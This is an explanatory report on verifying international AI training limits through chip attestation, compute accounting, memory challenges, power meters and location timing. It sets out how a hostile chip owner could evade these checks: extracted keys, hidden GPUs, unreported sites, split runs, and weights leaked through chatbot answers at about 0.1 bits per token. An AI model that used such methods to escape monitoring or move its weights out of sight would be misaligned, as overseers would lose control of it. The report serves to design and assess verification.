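### Trust in the manufacturer

Even if nobody could extract a key from a chip, the inspector would still depend on the chip's maker, which certifies the keys. Anyone who controls the maker's certifying keys can invent any number of processors, while a thief with one stolen chip key can impersonate only that chip. Gloria Z considers this dependence the hardest part of TEE hardware to accept.

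People mostly have to take the makers' word for who created a key and who has held it since. Nvidia, for example, says it destroys its copies. A foreign government also has to consider what the makers might be ordered to do.

The problem differs depending on who inspects whom. Suppose the United States and China agree to limit AI training, and both use American chips:

- When China inspects an American data centre, it has to worry that Washington could order the chip makers to certify machines that don't exist.
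- When the United States inspects a Chinese data centre, the makers are unlikely to help China cheat. But China has the chips and can try to extract their keys.

Neither side gets evidence it can rely on, though for different reasons. If China used its own chips, the United States would face both problems.

A state that buys foreign chips may also fear that they contain hidden controls. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia says its GPUs have no kill switches or backdoors and argues against laws that would require them. That may well be true, but outsiders can do little to confirm it. Even Gu and colleagues, in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), had to offer "well-reasoned speculations" about the components they couldn't reach. Allies face a milder version of this problem, since European governments hope to use confidential computing to depend less on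 foreign cloud companies.

#### Revoking a bad key

If a key leaks, the chip maker can revoke the key's certificate so that verifiers reject reports signed with it, but only if someone discovers the leak. Unlike the researchers, who announced their success, a state that had extracted a key would keep it secret and go on using it.

Makers may also be slow to act on known weaknesses. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk records that in 2022, vulnerable Intel platforms still had trusted status months after researchers disclosed the flaws. After October 2025, a strict policy of withdrawing trust from every affected model would have been almost impossible to apply. According to Goodin, TEE.fail works on every Intel CPU that supports TDX or SGX, so the policy would have left no Intel processors for attestation.

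Revocation could also be abused. A government could press a chip maker to revoke the certificates of a rival's processors, and a compliant data centre using them would then fail its next inspection. A treaty would have to specify who may revoke a certificate, on what evidence, and what the owner of the affected chips can do in response.

### Remedies and how far along they are

Most of these weaknesses have a proposed remedy, but some of the remedies have not been implemented, and several work only if inspectors get access to the hardware before its owner does.

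| Weakness | Proposed remedy | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The owner can open the server | Tamper-evident enclosures | Apple uses tamper sensors on its own servers. Resisting a state still requires research |
| The verifier doesn't know where the server is | Location checks, lists of approved CPUs, inspection | Several blockchain services are introducing the first two |
| One stolen key can be enough | Reports from several vendors' chips together | Apple has adopted this rule for some components. A draft standard covers Intel and Nvidia |
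| Outsiders can't examine the chip's design | Open hardware designs | Some are in commercial products, but manufacturing is still opaque |
| The maker might keep a copy of the key | Keys derived from physical variation in each chip | Proposed for this purpose. The H100 uses a key burned in at the factory |
| Memory encryption gives too little protection | Stronger encryption in new chips | Unsolved at server scale without a large cost |

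A tamper-evident enclosure can work without keeping the owner out, as long as it leaves a mark that an inspector will find or erases the keys when someone opens it. O'Gara and colleagues consider strong protection against tampering essential, possibly strong enough to resist state attackers, and list it among the problems that need more research. Apple can rely on its sensors because it seals its own servers against outsiders, but under a treaty someone other than the owner would have to do the sealing. Sealing chips that have already been delivered might be too late, because the owner could have extracted the keys first. Inspectors would need a way to give those chips new keys after sealing them, or the treaty would have to rely on new chips.

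After the TEE.fail attack, according to Chuang and colleagues, several services began checking that a machine was in a secure cloud facility. A stricter check accepts attestation reports only from specific CPUs known to be in such facilities. Secret Network, a blockchain service that the researchers had attacked, now admits only operators on a list of known ones. Meta told Goodin that WhatsApp's protections would stop an attacker from impersonating its servers, but it didn't dispute that the attack could extract secrets from AMD's TEE.

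These measures assume that somebody trustworthy runs the building. In a state's own data centre, foreign inspectors would have to guard the servers, through frequent visits or a permanent presence. Attestation would still help them, because it could show which model a sealed server is running, which they couldn't tell by watching it. But it wouldn't replace the inspectors, because it would depend on them to prevent tampering.

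*TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal et al., May 2026) is an Internet-Draft that defines a format for attesting an Intel confidential VM and its Nvidia GPUs on Microsoft's cloud as one unit. The format is meant to prevent anyone from substituting a different component before the verifier releases a secret. Internet-Drafts are works in progress, and this version was due to expire in November.

Linking the CPU and GPU attestation reports won't protect against a stolen CPU key if only the CPU signs the link. The GPU, or a third chip, would also have to sign something that identified the VM, so that a forger would need keys from two vendors. That would be a real obstacle for a dishonest manufacturer, especially if the vendors were in rival countries. It would be less of an obstacle for a chip owner with a good laboratory, who has physical access to both chips.

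**Open designs.** OpenTitan and Caliptra are published designs for the part of a chip that holds its keys and checks its firmware. Experts from both sides of a treaty could read the designs and look for backdoors. Gloria Z was pessimistic about this approach until she saw companies supporting such projects, and she notes that some designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. An inspector who has read the design still needs evidence that the factory followed it. Even a well-designed key store can't protect a key that leaks from another part of the machine.

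Manufacturing leaves tiny random differences between chips. A circuit called a physically unclonable function turns these differences into a number from which the chip can derive its key. The factory never has to generate a key and burn it in, so it has no copy to destroy or keep. But someone still has to record which public key came from which genuine chip. A dishonest manufacturer could add a key that didn't come from any chip, so inspectors would want to watch the recording in the factory.

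### Can the faults be fixed?

Gloria Z calls the security problems "numerous and fixable". She accepts that today's TEEs are too vulnerable for a treaty, but expects years of hostile testing and more open designs to make them trustworthy, and thinks AI's skill at finding security flaws will speed this up. She is less confident about the manufacturers' keys, which she lists among the problems with no settled design. There is some evidence that companies will do more than they formally promise. In December 2025, AMD released mitigations for a different physical attack that was also out of scope, described in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

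Others think the design fails against someone who possesses the chip. HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, told Goodin the enclave was "really a Band-Aid" on a very hard problem. Chuang and colleagues expect physical attacks like theirs to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Gloria Z acknowledges that companies gain little from making a product robust against extreme adversaries, so commercial demand may not change this.

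For chips already in data centres, the proof probably wouldn't hold against a hostile owner. Intel can't repair the memory encryption in processors it has sold, and their owners can try each new attack for as long as the chips are in use. The keys must stay secret throughout that time, because an owner who extracts them even once without being noticed can defeat the proof.

Future chips could help even if a state could still break them, as long as the attack was slow and destructive enough for inspectors to notice. For example, if extracting a key took three months in a laboratory and usually destroyed the processor, inspectors who counted the sealed servers every month would find one missing. Such a chip is more achievable than one that no state could ever open, but no chip maker has yet shown that its AI hardware meets even this lower standard.

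## What about computing that nobody reports?

The owner can break the rule even if every report the inspector receives is true, because each report describes only one protected machine at one moment. A server with eight GPUs could run the approved model on seven and a banned one on the eighth, in a separate virtual machine. Gloria Z points out that confidential VMs on the same server have no access to information about each other, so the approved VM can't reveal what the other is running.

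The owner could also start the approved software only for checks, or use a chip that isn't on the inspector's list. Demanding reports from every listed GPU at once, at random times, would make it harder to hide work on those GPUs, but it wouldn't reveal an unlisted one.

### How much does 1% matter?

Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, whose owner secretly diverts 1% of the computing power. A draft treaty from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations.

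- Whole data centre: 10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁹ operations a second
- Diverted 1%: 10¹⁷ operations a second
- Time to reach the limit: 10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

| Share diverted | Equivalent number of GPUs | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 3.2 years |
| 1% | 100 | 116 days |
| 5% | 500 | 23 days |
| 10% | 1,000 | 12 days |

The calculation assumes that the diverted GPUs work on a single training run at full speed. Real training is slower, and at 40% of full speed the diverted 1% would need 289 days. But an owner with ten such data centres could combine the diverted computing and finish in a tenth of the time.

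The choice of limit matters even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposed agreements with limits on total training computation ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At the highest limit, the same 1% would take 317 years.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

An owner could try to show that permitted work used enough of its chip time to leave too little for a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) calls this compute accounting. A cheating owner would have a reason to exaggerate how long permitted jobs took, for example by declaring 100 GPU-hours for a job that took 90 and using the other ten for something else.

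Inspectors can catch this by rerunning a random sample of the declared jobs, much as AFTUNE rechecks blocks of a computation. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* checks will find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of detecting it. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre.

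The rerun has to give the same answer, which is difficult because GPUs can round numbers differently depending on how they group the work. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports experiments that reproduced models' outputs exactly on Nvidia hardware without slowing the models down. This requires the operator to record details such as the chip type and how many requests ran together, and the software to avoid certain operations whose order can vary. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) instead tolerates small differences, but the checker needs the provider's random seeds and its procedure for choosing each token. For training, Ansari rates replaying logged segments of a run as still requiring research.

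Even an exact rerun can leave some chip time unexplained. Training software often repeats calculations to save memory, and Scher and Thiergart warn that an owner could exploit the difference between the operations a job needs and those the chip performs. A mismatch may also have an innocent cause, such as a hardware fault. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch.

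The larger problem is that sampling declared jobs can't reveal a job the owner never declared, so inspectors need a record that the owner doesn't write.

### Recording all the traffic

Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every data cable between the data centre and the outside world. The device would hash all the traffic and send the inspector only the hashes. The owner would keep the data and, when challenged, show in a secure facility that declared work produced it. If an undeclared job sent its results out, the owner could not reproduce that traffic from any declared job.

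Neither side would have to trust the other's chips. Optical splitters would let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, and the device would rewrite packet headers and adjust timing to remove places where the owner could hide a message. Nobody has built the complete device yet.

The design tries to stop hidden results from leaving, but it doesn't stop the hidden computing. It also leaves a surprisingly large leak. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an owner could hide about 0.1 bits in each token of a chatbot's answers without a rerun detecting it. With 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this adds up:

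200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

A one-terabyte model could leave the building in less than three days, spread across ordinary answers. Exact reruns would close most of this leak.

### Challenging the memory

A hidden job also needs memory for its data. An inspector could fill most of a GPU's memory with random data, then ask at unpredictable times for a calculation that uses all of that data. If the owner had moved the random data elsewhere to make room for a hidden job, the answer would arrive late.

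Monfared, Ganji and colleagues tested this and three other probes in February 2026, in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. They wanted signals that might be useful even if the inspector trusted neither the server nor the GPU.

| Probe | What the GPU has to do | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Search for an input whose hash is below a set value | T4 |
| Delay function | Perform a long chain of calculations, each of which needs the previous result | T4 |
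| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large matrices on the circuits that do most AI arithmetic | H100 |
| Memory residency | Hash a large block of data stored in its own memory | H100 |

When the researchers ran language models alongside the probes, the answers slowed down. For proof of work and the matrix puzzle, larger models caused longer delays. The memory test gave the clearest signal. With a 60 GB block, the H100 took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in the server's ordinary memory than when it was in the GPU's own memory, and the two sets of timings were easy to tell apart. A model with 72 billion parameters didn't fit in the GPU's memory beside the block, so part of the block had to be stored elsewhere, which caused a detectable delay.

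The first three probes run continuously. In a ten-minute comparison, all three increased power use, and proof of work and the delay function noticeably slowed the language model. The memory test, which runs at random intervals of up to two minutes, had almost no effect on power use or the model's speed. But it uses 60 GB, three-quarters of a standard H100's memory, which a large approved model would need. A hidden model small enough to fit in the remaining 20 GB might still pass the test. Gloria Z suggests testing whether the approved model's own weights are in memory, which would waste less space.

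Monfared and colleagues did not set a threshold for raising an alarm or measure how often alarms would be false. They tested competing programs, but not an owner trying to fool the test. Their method for tying an answer to the hardware identifies only the GPU model, so an owner could use a spare H100 to produce the answer expected from a busy one.

A more drastic option is to wipe the memory. The inspector sends a short seed, from which the machine computes enough data to overwrite its entire memory. The inspector then requests values from random locations under a strict time limit. samdorey calculates in *Memory Wipes* that the test server's processor could compute 40,900 hashes in a millisecond, but recreating a missing value would take at least 65,536. A machine that answers within a millisecond must have stored the value, so it has no room for a half-trained secret model.

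The method erased more than 1,900 MB of a Raspberry Pi's 2 GB of memory. From tests on an H200 server, samdorey estimates that wiping one server tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, or more than 24 hours if its disks were wiped too. Inspectors would also have to wipe all connected machines at the same time, since the owner could otherwise move the secret data from one to another.

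### Reading the power meter

Every operation uses energy, which a meter on the power cable can measure without relying on the owner's software. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested how much computing an owner could hide from such a meter. They used Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100.

Operations don't all use the same amount of energy. Even with 16-bit numbers throughout, the A100 used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, depending mostly on which numbers it multiplied. An owner can run the declared work on numbers that take little energy to multiply, let the inspector assume they took more, and use the difference for hidden work. The lowest-energy hidden operation used about 0.51 picojoules.

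Kimpson and colleagues express the hidden work as a share of what the machine could do if it spent all its time on declared work. Available energy limits the hidden work, and so does the time left on the machine. The worst case comes when declared work takes up 42% of capacity:

- Energy: 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.90, plus 0.26 for uncertainty about the machine's background power use, gives 1.16
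- Time: 0.58 of the capacity is free, and hidden work with 8-bit numbers can run twice as fast, which also gives 1.16

The meter can't rule out hidden work of up to 116% of the machine's normal capacity, though real schedules may not reach that limit. In a trial, the researchers hid work worth 41% of capacity while using the same energy as a run with no hidden work.

The upper limit falls to 34% if inspectors rerun the declared work, and to 7.1% if they can also assume that the hidden work resembles the language-model calculations in the study. It falls to 5.9% if they can also rule out the low background power of a cold GPU. But rerunning the work helps only if inspectors know the chip's clock speed, which they have no deployable way to observe. Without the clock speed, the limit stays near 100%.

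These figures come from individual A100s and use the chip's own energy counter, so a whole data centre with outside meters could behave differently. If the 5.9% figure applied to Gloria Z's example, it would still be enough to reach 10²⁴ operations in about 20 days.

### Which chips exist, and where are they?

All these checks need a list of chips that inspectors could compare with the identifiers in attestation reports. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is feasible because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make the fast memory those processors need.

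Chips already sold are harder to account for. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Its survey of large data centres covered buildings that hold only 15% of the world's total.

A chip's certificate can't supply the missing address, because the key it vouches for works equally well in any building. To find the chip, an inspector needs evidence from outside it, such as how quickly it answers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that takes 0.79 milliseconds there and back can't have come from further than 79 kilometres away:

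½ × 0.00079 × 200,000 = 79

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, used 169 probes around the world to time replies from a rented B200 server. After they discarded one physically impossible reading, the rest placed the server within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. Results depend heavily on having a probe nearby. In another test, which measured from a rented GPU to 30 landmarks, the tightest limit on the GPU's distance from any landmark was 3,168 kilometres. The check accepted Reykjavik as well as the claimed location, Sofia.

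A circle of 44 kilometres can confirm a city but not a building. An owner can also delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that something is close, while a slow one proves very little.

The probes timed a network port on the server, not the GPU itself, so a server in an approved city could answer on behalf of a chip elsewhere. Alpay and Alpay propose linking the reply to a fingerprint of tiny delays inside the GPU. They could distinguish GPUs of different models but did not test two of the same model. A timed signature from the chip's own key would be a stronger link, but each millisecond of uncertainty about how long signing takes would add 100 kilometres to the radius.

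### Which checks need the owner's help?

| Check | What the owner has to do | Use against a hidden site |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning declared work | Keep records and submit samples | None |
| Memory challenges | Run them on every GPU | None |
| Network taps and on-site power meters | Let inspectors install and guard them | None |
| Location timing | Connect the chip and answer | None |
| Production and sales records | Nothing, if makers and sellers cooperate | Can reveal that chips are missing |
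| Utility power records | Nothing, if the utility cooperates | Can point to large, steady users |
| Satellite images | Nothing | Can find large sites |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Nothing | Possible at any size, but unpredictable |

An inspector will notice if an owner refuses a check on a listed chip, but won't know to check an unlisted one. Lucid Computing, which is building a 16-GPU test site for monitoring devices, acknowledges in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* that it can't verify computing that is both undeclared and done without those devices. Gloria Z counts completeness among the problems with "no settled design".

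Satellites are good at finding large data centres. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searches satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. It would have as much computing power as the diverted 1%, so it could also reach 10²⁴ operations in 116 days. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 or more H100s. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours.

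For hidden sites, people may be a better source of evidence than hardware. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work, partly because these need little new technology. The success of these methods depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, but a container of 100 GPUs needs very few staff.

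## Can attestation cover a frontier training run?

Each governance prototype that reported a GPU inside the protected boundary used only one. PAL\*M trained GPT-2 on a single H100, and the OpenMined and Gemini pilots each ran an already trained model on one. Frontier developers train on many thousands of GPUs at once. One site that NVIDIA is planning with the company Noetra will have 27,500.

Those GPUs can't work independently. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) describes each step of training. The model makes predictions on a batch of data, then a backward pass through its layers computes how each weight should change. If several GPUs share the work, they have to combine their results into one update before the next step. A run often has millions of steps.

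Anyone who can alter the updates sent between GPUs can change the model, even if every GPU is genuine and every dataset has the right hash. An inspector therefore needs evidence about the traffic between machines as well as about the machines themselves.

### How many GPUs Nvidia can protect together

On Hopper, Nvidia's basic confidential mode gives each confidential VM one GPU. Protected PCIe mode gives one VM all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. Nvidia made this mode generally available with version 12.8 of CUDA, its GPU programming software. But data travels unencrypted over NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs, so its security depends on the switches and the wiring, both of which a hostile owner might be able to tap.

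Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic. According to NVIDIA's *Configuring Multi-GPU Passthrough Support*, this takes the switches out of the trusted computing base. A tampered switch could still block traffic but couldn't read the updates.

Nvidia's documents conflict on when this became possible. In an August 2025 white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a mode with up to eight Blackwell GPUs in one VM. In release notes published the same month, NVIDIA (2025) allowed only one and called the limit temporary. The white paper described what the hardware was designed to do, while the release notes covered what customers could run at the time.

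The change came with a later driver. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a customer complained that NVLink didn't appear in an eight-GPU confidential VM and was promised support in a future release. A customer later confirmed that eight B200s worked with driver 590. Nvidia's *Release Notes* for its confidential container software list several B200s in one VM from version 1.0.0, and the newer B300 from version 1.1.0. By June 2026, two groups outside Nvidia had measured eight-GPU Blackwell servers.

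So confidential mode now supports several GPUs, at least on these servers, but the configurations that Nvidia documents in detail are still limited to eight.

The next step up is a rack such as Vera Rubin NVL72, which combines 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nvidia advertises confidential computing across all of it. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported the announcement in January, with availability from Nvidia's partners due in the second half of the year. Nvidia has since described the rack as "in full production", and GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* names eleven cloud providers that are adopting Nvidia's confidential computing. These reports don't establish that a customer can already attest a whole rack, and Nvidia's *Supported Platforms*, which lists the hardware validated for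 its confidential containers, includes no rack of any generation.

| Hardware | Largest protected unit | Traffic between GPUs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200, basic mode | 1 GPU | None | Available |
| H100 and H200, Protected PCIe | 8 GPUs and 4 switches | Unencrypted | Available |
| B200 | 8 GPUs | Encrypted | Available since driver 590, previously 1 GPU |
| B300 | 8 GPUs | Encrypted | Available |
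| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs | Protected, according to Nvidia | Announced and in production, but not in the support table |

Even a fully protected rack would be a small part of a large run. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would need 139 such racks, and the updates would still have to travel between them over an ordinary data-centre network.

In the eight-GPU modes, Nvidia requires all the GPUs in the server to go to the same VM, so approved software could count eight different chip identifiers and confirm to an inspector that no GPU was left over for a hidden job. That evidence has to come from the server itself, because the owner can choose another configuration. Under the August 2025 release notes, an owner could instead run several VMs on one Hopper server, each with one GPU.

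### What protection costs on eight GPUs

Training loses more speed than well-configured inference does. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* puts the loss at about 3% for a large model answering queries on eight B200s, and at 10–13% for training on the same server. Verma and Drean, who work at Tinfoil, measured larger training losses:

| Source | Hardware | Training | Throughput lost |
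|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | 8 B200s | Two in-house models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters | 10–13% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 18.0% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, small adapter only | 32.3% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 21.0% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, small adapter only | 29.7% |

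Training only an adapter takes less arithmetic per step but almost as much coordination, so the fixed overhead of confidential mode takes up a larger share of the time. A frontier run trains all the weights, so its loss should be closer to the lower figures. A 90-day run would take 100 to 103 days with a 10–13% loss of throughput, or 110 to 114 days with an 18–21% loss.

Both groups traced much of the slowdown to communication, but they disagree about the cause. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* attributes the entire training slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Verma and Drean found that each exchange took an extra 10–15 microseconds on Blackwell and 9–13 on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt NVLink. They concluded that most of the delay comes from preparing each exchange in Nvidia's closed firmware, not from the encryption. The similar delay on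 Hopper makes their explanation more convincing, at least for small exchanges.

Blackwell also has a penalty that appears only with several GPUs. Both groups found that starting a piece of work took roughly twice as long in the eight-GPU mode as with one GPU. Verma and Drean saw no such increase on Hopper and couldn't explain the difference.

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) found that GPT-2-XL trained 3.03 times slower on four protected GPUs than on unprotected ones. The study predates Nvidia's release of encrypted NVLink, so it is weak evidence of how a current Blackwell server would perform. It does show how much training can slow down when the software wasn't designed for protected communication.

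### The gap between servers

None of these tests covers traffic between servers, where a frontier run would depend most on protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes this traffic as structurally harder to protect but doesn't measure it.

Clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read a GPU's memory directly. Nvidia's August 2025 release notes list GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with confidential mode. Without it, a training update has to leave the GPU through the encrypted channel to the CPU, cross the network, and enter another GPU through a second encrypted channel.

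A rough calculation shows why this matters. A model with 70 billion parameters produces about 140 gigabytes of updates at 16-bit precision. If eight GPUs share them, each has to send 17.5 gigabytes. Using the approximate speeds measured between a B200 and its CPU:

- Confidential mode: 17.5 ÷ 10 = 1.75 seconds
- Normal mode: 17.5 ÷ 52 ≈ 0.34 seconds

The updates then take about as long to enter the GPUs at the other end. Software can hide some of this delay by sending finished parts of the updates while the GPUs compute the rest, and Nvidia may have since lifted the restriction. But the loss across a cluster could be much larger than the 10–13% loss inside one server.

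The network equipment also affects security, because the cards, cables and switches between servers lie outside the confidential VMs and a hostile owner controls them. If the VMs encrypt and authenticate their messages, the owner can delay or drop updates but can't alter them undetected. If the VMs send updates without these protections to save time, the owner can change the model from a switch while every server still produces valid reports.

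### Turning server reports into evidence about a run

Suppose an inspector wants to confirm that a company trained its model with approved software, on approved data, using only the servers it declared. No governance prototype has done this across a cluster, but the methods used on single machines suggest how it might work:

1. **Admit each server.** Before a server joins, it provides its CPU report and the reports from its eight GPUs. On Hopper, the check would also have to cover the switches.
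2. **Tie the network links to the servers.** Each confidential VM ties a new public key to its CPU report. Other VMs accept a connection only from a key that belongs to an admitted server.
3. **Keep a membership list.** The software records which servers joined or left, and at which training step.
4. **Hash the data and the checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model and everything needed to resume training. Each server hashes the data it reads and its part of every checkpoint.
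5. **Sign a record for each stretch of training.** The record combines the hashes from all the servers.
6. **Link the records.** The checkpoint at the end of one stretch must match the checkpoint at the start of the next.

The signed record in step 5 could take this form:

signature over [run name, software measurement, starting checkpoint, data hash, membership list, ending checkpoint]

Step 2 would be cumbersome if every server had to check every other one, because a cluster with 1,250 servers has 780,625 pairs. An attested coordinator could instead check each server once and give it a certificate for this run, which takes 1,250 checks. The coordinator would then become an attractive target, because anyone who took it over could admit an ordinary server.

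Hashing the checkpoints should be manageable. PAL\*M took about 27 seconds to hash 15 gigabytes of weights. At that rate, one machine would need about an hour to hash the two terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model at 16-bit precision. If 1,250 servers split the work, each would hash 1.6 gigabytes in about three seconds. A full checkpoint also contains the training software's working data and would take several times as long.

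For the training data, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each server could return a proof for its share of the dataset, and that a verifier could combine the multiset hashes. The earlier toy dataset had the values 7, 12 and 5, a modulus of 101 and a reference value of 16. If server A reads the first two records and server B reads the third, the result is the same:

- Server A: 7 × 12 = 84
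- Server B: 5
- Combined: 84 × 5 = 420, which leaves a remainder of 16

This confirms that the servers together read the approved data, but not that they combined their updates correctly or were even training the same model.

Parts of this scheme have precedents. Chantasantitam and colleagues describe VerifiableFL, which uses confidential VMs to produce evidence about federated learning, where separate participants train a shared model without pooling their data. They also describe Atlas, which uses a transparency log to publish attestations for successive stages of a model's development but excludes the GPU from its trusted computing base.

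### Are there too many reports?

A large cluster would produce an enormous number of attestation reports, which might look like the main obstacle. Consider 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers, with an inspector checking every GPU once an hour for 90 days:

- Hours: 90 × 24 = 2,160
- GPU reports: 10,000 × 2,160 = 21.6 million
- CPU reports: 1,250 × 2,160 = 2.7 million

That is fewer than three GPU reports a second. If checking each one took a second of processor time, three processor cores could keep up. If each report and its certificates took 10 kilobytes, all the GPU reports would fit in 216 gigabytes, a small fraction of the storage such a cluster needs.

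A GPU's report doesn't name its job or the other GPUs it worked with. Even with all 21.6 million reports and every signature valid, the inspector couldn't tell from them whether the GPUs took part in one huge training run, ran hundreds of small ones, or sat idle.

An owner might have good reason to hide the connection. Ansari warns that developers could avoid a limit on training computation by distributing a run across reporting boundaries. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. If each GPU in the example performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that speed:

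10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.776 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

The owner could declare this as four unrelated runs of about 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations each, all below the threshold, even though each run after the first would start from the previous run's final checkpoint. Hourly GPU reports wouldn't reveal the connection, but checkpoint hashes would, as long as the approved software recorded every checkpoint it loaded.

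An owner could also copy a checkpoint out of the declared run and continue training it on unreported chips. This would be harder if, from the first step, the software encrypted the checkpoints and released the keys only to admitted servers.

### When servers fail or leave

Hardware fails during long runs, so the membership list has to change. If each server broke down once every 1,000 days on average, a cluster of 1,250 would have more than 100 breakdowns in 90 days. Each replacement server would need a fresh attestation and a new certificate, and the record would have to show exactly when that server took over.

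Even an innocent failure can upset the hashes. Return to the toy dataset, and suppose server A fails after reading the first record. Its replacement starts again and reads both of A's records. A verifier who multiplies together everything the servers read gets:

7 × 7 × 12 × 5 = 2,940, which leaves a remainder of 11

The expected value is 16, so an honest run looks like a run on altered data. The software has to discard the failed server's hash, along with any training it did since the last checkpoint. But a cheating owner could exploit a rule that lets the software discard work by training on banned data, keeping the result and reporting the server as broken. The record therefore has to link each discarded hash to a return to an earlier checkpoint.

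Confidential mode may itself cause some interruptions. According to the August 2025 release notes, an application in Hopper's eight-GPU mode crashes if it runs out of the numbers that make each encrypted transfer unique. Changing the encryption keys would renew the supply, but this mode can't change them while the VM is running, so Nvidia advises restarting the VM. The server would then have to repeat attestation.

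If a server drops out, the inspector can't tell from the remaining 1,249 servers' reports whether it broke down or is working on something else. But the training software would detect the absence quickly because the servers exchange updates at every step. Its record is therefore more precise than one from hourly checks.

### One dishonest server

Suppose the owner has extracted the attestation key from one server's CPU and uses it to pass off altered software as the approved version. The coordinator admits the server, and the other 1,249 servers accept its updates.

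This server could report the hash of the approved data while training on banned data, such as a collection of pathogen research. The other 1,249 servers' reports would be true, but the combined record would be false, and the finished model would still have learned from the banned data.

Averaging the updates doesn't solve this. If every honest server submits a change of 0.01 to a certain weight, the dishonest one can raise the average change to 0.5 by submitting about 612.5. Software could easily reject such a large change, but the server's owner could instead send small changes that look normal at each step and add up over many thousands of steps.

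Inspectors could rerun randomly chosen pieces of the work, each covering one server at one step. If a single server cheated at every step, 1 in 1,250 pieces would be false. Inspectors would need about 3,700 reruns to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Each rerun would also need the model's exact state at that step, which the cluster would have to save or rebuild from an earlier checkpoint.

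Chantasantitam and colleagues think PAL\*M can extend to training on many machines, but say that corrupted machines, the complexity of verification and Byzantine resilience (the ability to reach the right result even when some participants send false or contradictory information) need more study. Ansari similarly counts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms that a treaty would need.

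### Claims that don't need the whole cluster

Some rules concern only the finished model. For example, an inspector can test whether a model can help with a cyberattack without knowing which 10,000 GPUs trained it. Attestation then has to cover only the server that runs the test.

A single server with eight B200s has about 1,464 gigabytes of usable memory. That is enough to hold the weights of a trillion-parameter model at 8-bit precision (1,000 gigabytes) but not at 16-bit (2,000 gigabytes). An inspector could test the 8-bit version, provided that the company also serves that version to its users.

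Larger models would need several servers even for a test. Trask and colleagues name clusters of many H100 or B200 servers with encrypted connections as their next milestone. Attesting a test on such a cluster is easier than attesting a training run, because a test can finish in hours, the weights don't change, and the evaluator can start again if a server fails.

A company could also prove that particular servers were not training a model. If each server attests that it runs software capable only of answering queries, the inspector can check the servers one at a time and doesn't need to know how they communicate. The proof covers only those servers, and only while they run that software. It also depends on someone having checked that the software can't train a model.

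An inspector couldn't use any of these narrower claims to determine how much computation or what data went into training a model. Inspectors would need that information to verify compliance with a treaty that limits the size of training runs, and they can't get it by testing the finished model.

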